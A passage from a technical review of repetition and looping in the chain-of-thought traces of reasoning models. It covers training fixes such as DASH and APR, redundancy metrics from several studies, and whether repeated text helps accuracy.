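| None (original model) | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 47.2% | 57.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 47.5% | 59.5% |

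DASH raised the average slightly, by 0.5 points with GRPO and 1.3 with Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO did better without DASH on AIME 2025. The largest gain was 4.1 points, for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

Responses under Dr. GRPO were equally long with and without DASH, but their wording differed. With DASH, phrases for abandoning an approach fell by 41% and expressions of doubt by 14%, while remarks that something can't be right rose by 13%. Lee and colleagues interpret this increase as better error checking, because accuracy also rose on three of the four benchmarks. In two AIME problems they describe, the original model found the right answer, moved away from it and ran out of tokens, while the trained model checked once and answered.

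Removing the reduced credit for repeated confirmations lowered the average for GRPO with DASH by only 0.7 points, whereas removing the partial credit lowered it by 2.9. The method does little about restatement that begins before any answer. If a trace never reaches the right answer, the text before its first stated answer has no effect on training, so a model that only restates the question gets no penalty.

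### Whether loops cause wrong answers

Higher scores after a repair that reduces looping are good evidence that loops cause some wrong answers, but not that they cause most of the failures in which they appear. Suppose a model loops in 23 of 100 runs before a repair and in one run afterwards. If it solves 11 of the 22 runs that no longer loop, its score rises by 11 points. The loops had prevented correct answers in those 11 runs, but the model would have failed the other 11 anyway. If the score didn't change, the loops would have accompanied the failures without causing them.

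Liquid AI attributes its gains entirely to reduced looping, because Antidoom's examples teach nothing new about mathematics or code. But the training also changes which token the model chooses at many uncertain points, which could help runs that would never have looped. Researchers could separate these effects by retraining randomly chosen tokens in the same way, and by scoring the problems on which the original model didn't loop.

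After the repair, the loops disappeared, and so did the benefit of a higher temperature. This makes the causal account more convincing, because a higher temperature should have kept helping if it had worked mainly by letting the models explore.

Stopping a loop helps less when the model can't do the task. Many runs still never reached an answer after decoding rules or neuron edits stopped their loops. Training on correct solutions doesn't easily supply the missing ability. Mu and colleagues took problems that a 1.5B model solved less than a quarter of the time and replaced some of its failed attempts with correct solutions by QwQ-32B. The model then did no better on AIME 2024 than one that continued ordinary training.

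## Whether repeated text does useful work

DeepSeek-R1, the large model from which DeepSeek distilled its smaller ones, also wrote far too much about the domain of log(x²), although it got the answer right. The first of the 86 steps in its trace restates the problem and solves it. The other 85 derive the answer again in different ways, consider whether the logarithm could be base 10 or base x, and return to the first answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents the trace as a case of extreme redundancy.

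If the first step already contains the answer, every later step takes time and money and gives the model another chance to enter a loop or abandon a correct result.

Some repetition is probably useful, however. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, and writing down an intermediate result lets later tokens build on it. A constraint from 5,000 tokens ago may get little attention until the model writes it again. Derivations also repeat expressions from line to line. A second calculation can catch a mistake in the first, so it can be worth doing even when the first turns out to be correct.

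### Stopping the trace early

Zhai and colleagues measure redundancy by cutting a trace short. They keep only the first step, close the trace and make the model answer. They repeat this with the first two steps, the first three and so on, until the answer is correct. If a trace has $N$ steps and the first correct answer comes after step $k^*$, its redundancy is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

The invented trace below looks for the smallest prime above 90.

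| Step | Text | Answer if stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the smallest prime above 90. | 91 |
| 2 | Even numbers are out, so I start with 91, 93, 95 and 97. | 91 |
| 3 | 91 is 7 × 13. | 93 |
| 4 | 93 is 3 × 31, and 95 is 5 × 19. | 97 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide 97, so the answer is 97. | 97 |
| 6 | In other words, I want the least prime that is more than 90. | 97 |
| 7 | Wait, is 91 really not prime? Yes, 7 × 13 is 91. | 97 |
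| 8 | 97 divided by 7 leaves 6, so 97 is prime. | 97 |
| 9 | Could the question include 90 itself? No, and 90 is even anyway. | 97 |
| 10 | The answer is 97. | 97 |

The first correct answer comes after step 4, so the redundancy is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. Step 5 counts as redundant even though it is the first to show that 97 is prime, because the test measures whether the model needs a step to produce the right answer, not whether the step helps justify it. A lucky guess also counts as a correct answer, so if the model had guessed 97 after step 1, the same text would score 90%, even if its next guess was wrong.

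Zhai and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem. They also repeated the test by having GPT-4o-mini, a model without reasoning training, answer from the shortened traces. The table shows average redundancy.

| Model | GSM8K, own answers | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | MATH-500, own answers | MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
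| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 60% | 91% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68% | 34% | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 91% | 34% | 91% | 31% |

These figures cover only the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended in a correct answer. A model that loops until the token limit normally gives no answer, so the test leaves out most of the traces where repetition does the most harm.

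In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median trace needed only its first step, so the model may not have needed a trace at all. The definition starts at one step, so it can't distinguish a useful first step from a question the model could have answered immediately. Forcing an answer before any reasoning would provide a baseline. The lower figures from GPT-4o-mini fit this explanation, since an outside reader may depend more on what the trace has worked out. Zhai and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style.

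Redundancy was lower on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest level of MATH-500, it dropped from 73% to 46% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B. One of R1's traces, on converting between number bases, had no redundancy by this test, because stopping before the last of its 45 steps gave the wrong answer. A fixed rule that cut 60% of every trace would have led to a wrong answer on this problem.

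### Copies that can stand in for each other

In a second test, Zhai and colleagues deleted one step at a time and kept the rest. Only 205 of 11,549 deletions (1.8%) changed the answer. This doesn't mean that 98% of the steps could be deleted together, because if a trace states a needed value twice, deleting either copy does no harm but deleting both may change the answer. Repetition therefore protects the trace against the loss of any one step, which also makes each step look unnecessary.

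Repetition doesn't always mean that a model has finished its work. To save tokens, researchers stopped R1's traces as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. R1 often restates an intermediate value just before using it in the last calculation, so the rule stopped many runs one step too soon.

The paper also tries to prove that overlong traces are unavoidable if training rewards only correct answers. It assumes a problem needs $K$ successful steps, where each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and concludes that no policy with a finite average length is optimal. The proof has a gap, because a model that stops once it has $K$ successes will always succeed, and it needs only $K/p$ attempts on average, or six if $K$ is 3 and $p$ is one half. The argument works better for a model that can't tell whether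 it has succeeded, because another attempt could then always help. Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to be brief, but it doesn't make endless text necessary.

### Mapping how steps depend on each other

Another approach treats a trace as a graph, with steps as points and arrows from each step to the later ones that use it. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, had one language model label the arrows and another judge which steps were redundant. They then calculated two kinds of loss, the share of the original steps removed by merging repeated ones and the further share removed by following an approximately shortest route through the steps the trace needs. If a 50-step trace shrinks to 45 steps after merging and to 20 on the shortest route, the losses are 10% and 50%.

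The table shows the averages for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and MiMo-7B-RL on GPQA.

| Traces | Repeated steps ("verification or exploration") | Inefficient path |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 0.0% | 25.1% |
| Middle third | 1.5% | 48.7% |
| Longest third | 19.2% | 72.6% |
| All | 6.6% | 49.0% |

Banfi and colleagues call the first kind of loss good redundancy and conclude that most of the excess is waste. Their labels don't support that split. The method counts any repeated step as verification or exploration, so a model that copied one sentence 50 times would score highly on useful checking. This is a real risk in their experiments because they ran R1-distilled models at a temperature of 0.1, where such models often loop. A worthwhile check in new words could also be labeled inefficient if the judge considered it redundant.

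The combined figure of about 56% is easier to interpret. It is an estimate of how much of a trace a well-organised solution could omit, and it rises to 92% for the longest third of traces. But these are a language model's judgments about the text, and the researchers didn't delete the steps to check whether the answers changed.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found a hint that some repetition helps. They had open reasoning models solve logic puzzles, broke the traces into single claims such as "this cell contains a tent", and used a program to check the claims against the puzzle. Their efficiency score follows the inferences from the starting claims and measures how widely they spread out. If a graph has $|V|$ claims, the solution needs $|C^*|$ of them and the spread has entropy $H$, the score is

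$$\eta = \frac{\ln|V| - H}{\ln|V| - \ln|C^*|}$$

Suppose there are 100 claims and the solution needs 10. The score is 1 if the reasoning spreads evenly over 10 claims, 0.70 if it spreads evenly over 20, and 0 if it spreads evenly over all 100.

Among solved puzzles, traces that restated each claim more often tended to score higher on efficiency, with a correlation of 0.27. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that recapping key constraints may act as an anchor. The positive correlation is a little surprising, since they designed the score to penalise restated claims. But they merge some restatements into the first occurrence when they build the graph, which could make the reasoning look more concentrated. The correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation, and the efficiency score doesn't measure accuracy. Researchers could test whether recaps act as an anchor by removing them from a trace,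 letting the model continue and counting how often it then breaks a constraint.

In the same study, longer traces tended to contain more verification relative to the part that led to the solution (a correlation of 0.53). Length was almost unrelated to efficiency.

### How much each step depends on earlier text

A graph shows which steps ought to matter, but the model may not use them that way. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, add the model's own probabilities. For each step, they compare the probabilities the model gives when it sees all the earlier steps with those it gives when it sees only the question. A large difference means that the step depends heavily on earlier text. A language model then identifies the steps that don't lead to the answer, and inefficiency is their share of the total:

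$$\text{inefficiency} = \frac{\text{dependence of the off-path steps}}{\text{dependence of all steps and the answer}}$$

If three steps have values of 6, 3 and 1, the answer has a value of 2, and only the second step is off the path, the inefficiency is 3/12, or 25%. A long aside adds little to the score if the model would have written it anyway, but an exact copy that is off the path could add a lot, because the earlier copies make it much more probable.

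The score changed as expected when the researchers changed the prompt. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on MATH, it was 36% with an ordinary prompt, 18% with a prompt that discouraged redundant reasoning, and 49% with one that asked for more detail on the off-path steps. The score was not consistently related to whether the answers were correct.

This measure captures how strongly the off-path steps depend on earlier text, but not how strongly the answer depends on them. To test the latter directly, the team deleted all the off-path steps and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

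Training on shortened responses also did no visible harm. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 78.2% of MATH problems whether it learned from its full correct responses or from versions without the off-path steps, and its average response fell from 641 tokens to 611. But these instruction-tuned models write only a few hundred tokens, so the result may not hold for 20,000-token traces in which the model keeps returning to earlier work.

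### A penalty that cost 9.7 points

The strongest claim for useful repetition comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who trained open models to reason in Greek. They applied a repetition penalty to an original model and to a fine-tuned one. The penalty suppressed loops in both, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points in the original model and by 9.7 in the fine-tuned one. They conclude that the original model loops when it has "nothing to say", whereas the fine-tuned model's repeated spans are "load-bearing", so removing them takes away part of its argument.

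The first half of that conclusion is reasonable. If the loops disappear and accuracy stays the same, they weren't helping, and they probably weren't causing many of the failures either.

The second half doesn't follow, because the penalty may also have damaged other text, as it did in the decoding experiments on code and mathematics. Greek text is probably more vulnerable to this damage because it takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in these models, so common word endings and fragments recur often. The original model, by contrast, wrote its traces mostly in English or a mixture of scripts.

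Some of the lost 9.7 points could also come from responses that reasoned correctly but formatted the answer badly. The prompts ask for a fixed closing line, and the released fine-tuned Qwen model already omitted it on 24% of the Greek questions, compared with under 4% in every subject for the original. Without that line, the scoring program has to search the rest of the response for an answer. A penalty on tokens already used could make the model omit the line more often, because the line has to repeat an option or number from the trace.

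Retraining one configuration with different random seeds moved its accuracy by up to 7.7 points. This variation matters less for the 9.7-point loss, which comes from switching a penalty on in the same model, without retraining. The loss may well be real for that model and much smaller for another training run. The paper doesn't give the strength of the penalty or the number of questions, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

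Researchers could separate the two explanations fairly easily by deleting the repeated spans from finished traces, deleting the same amount of other text from a second set, and comparing the forced answers. They could also switch the penalty off once the trace ends. Until someone runs such a test, damage to ordinary text seems the more likely explanation for most of the loss.

### Rereading the question

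Repeating the problem has a plausible benefit that repeating a finished calculation lacks. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of each token reflects only that token and the ones before it. If a word problem gives six quantities and then asks about two of them, the model processes all six before it reaches the question that identifies the relevant two. If it repeats the quantities at the start of its trace, its new representations of them can also reflect the question.

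The first step of R1's log(x²) trace fits this account, but R1 might have answered just as well without restating the problem. None of the studies above compares accuracy with and without rereading. A good experiment would compare a prompt that contains the question twice with one that contains it once, followed by unrelated text of the same length, to rule out a benefit from extra tokens alone. Even a clear gain from a second reading would not show that a tenth helps.

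### Checking a finished answer

Checks are the hardest kind of repetition to judge, because a check that finds no error looks useless only in hindsight. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking a step during the derivation and rechecking a complete answer. It finds the first sentence that contains the model's final answer and treats the rest of the trace as a redundant tail. In the ten-step example, the model first writes 97 as its answer in step 5, so the tail is the remaining 50% of the trace. The sufficiency test gives 60%, because the model could already have answered correctly after step 4.

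This measure also works on wrong answers, unlike the sufficiency test. In traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the tail averaged 39.8% of the text when the answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. The model therefore used a similar share of its text to recheck right and wrong answers, and the rechecking did not correct the wrong ones.

On MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.78% of cases, so stopping there would change the answer in the other 4.22%. Accuracy would fall by 4.22 points if every revision had corrected a mistake, and by less if some had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The figure comes from one small model, and a model better at finding its own mistakes could lose more.

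Rechecking can also stop a correct answer from counting, because the model may run out of tokens before it submits the answer. Chang and colleagues looked at traces that hadn't finished within 8,192 tokens. On average across four benchmarks, 23% of these traces already contained the correct answer, and about 61% of the text in that group came after it.

Their remedy uses reinforcement learning that penalises only the tail, so a model can still check its work before it reaches an answer. Compared with the original R1-distilled models, the trained versions wrote 52.8% less at 1.5 billion parameters and 56.7% less at 7 billion, while accuracy improved by 16.3% and 11.5%. The training also rewarded correct answers, so removing checks doesn't explain all of the improvement in accuracy. But the results show that a model can lose most of this rechecking and still become more accurate.

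### What can be cut

Once a model is stuck in a verbatim loop, further copies are the safest text to remove. Cutting them reduced accuracy only a little in the experiments with the word-salad classifier, and suppressing loops barely reduced the original model's accuracy in the Greek study. A second or third check of a complete answer is nearly as safe to remove on problems like those in MATH500, especially if it repeats the same calculation. A check by a different method is more valuable, but none of these studies measures its effect separately.

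Restated constraints, intermediate values and expressions that the model needs for its next line should stay. They can look exactly like waste until the model uses them, as R1's failed stopping rule showed. For the same reason, the high redundancy figures overstate how much a working system could save. Zhai and colleagues found the earliest sufficient step by comparing each forced answer with the known solution, which a system solving a new problem doesn't have.
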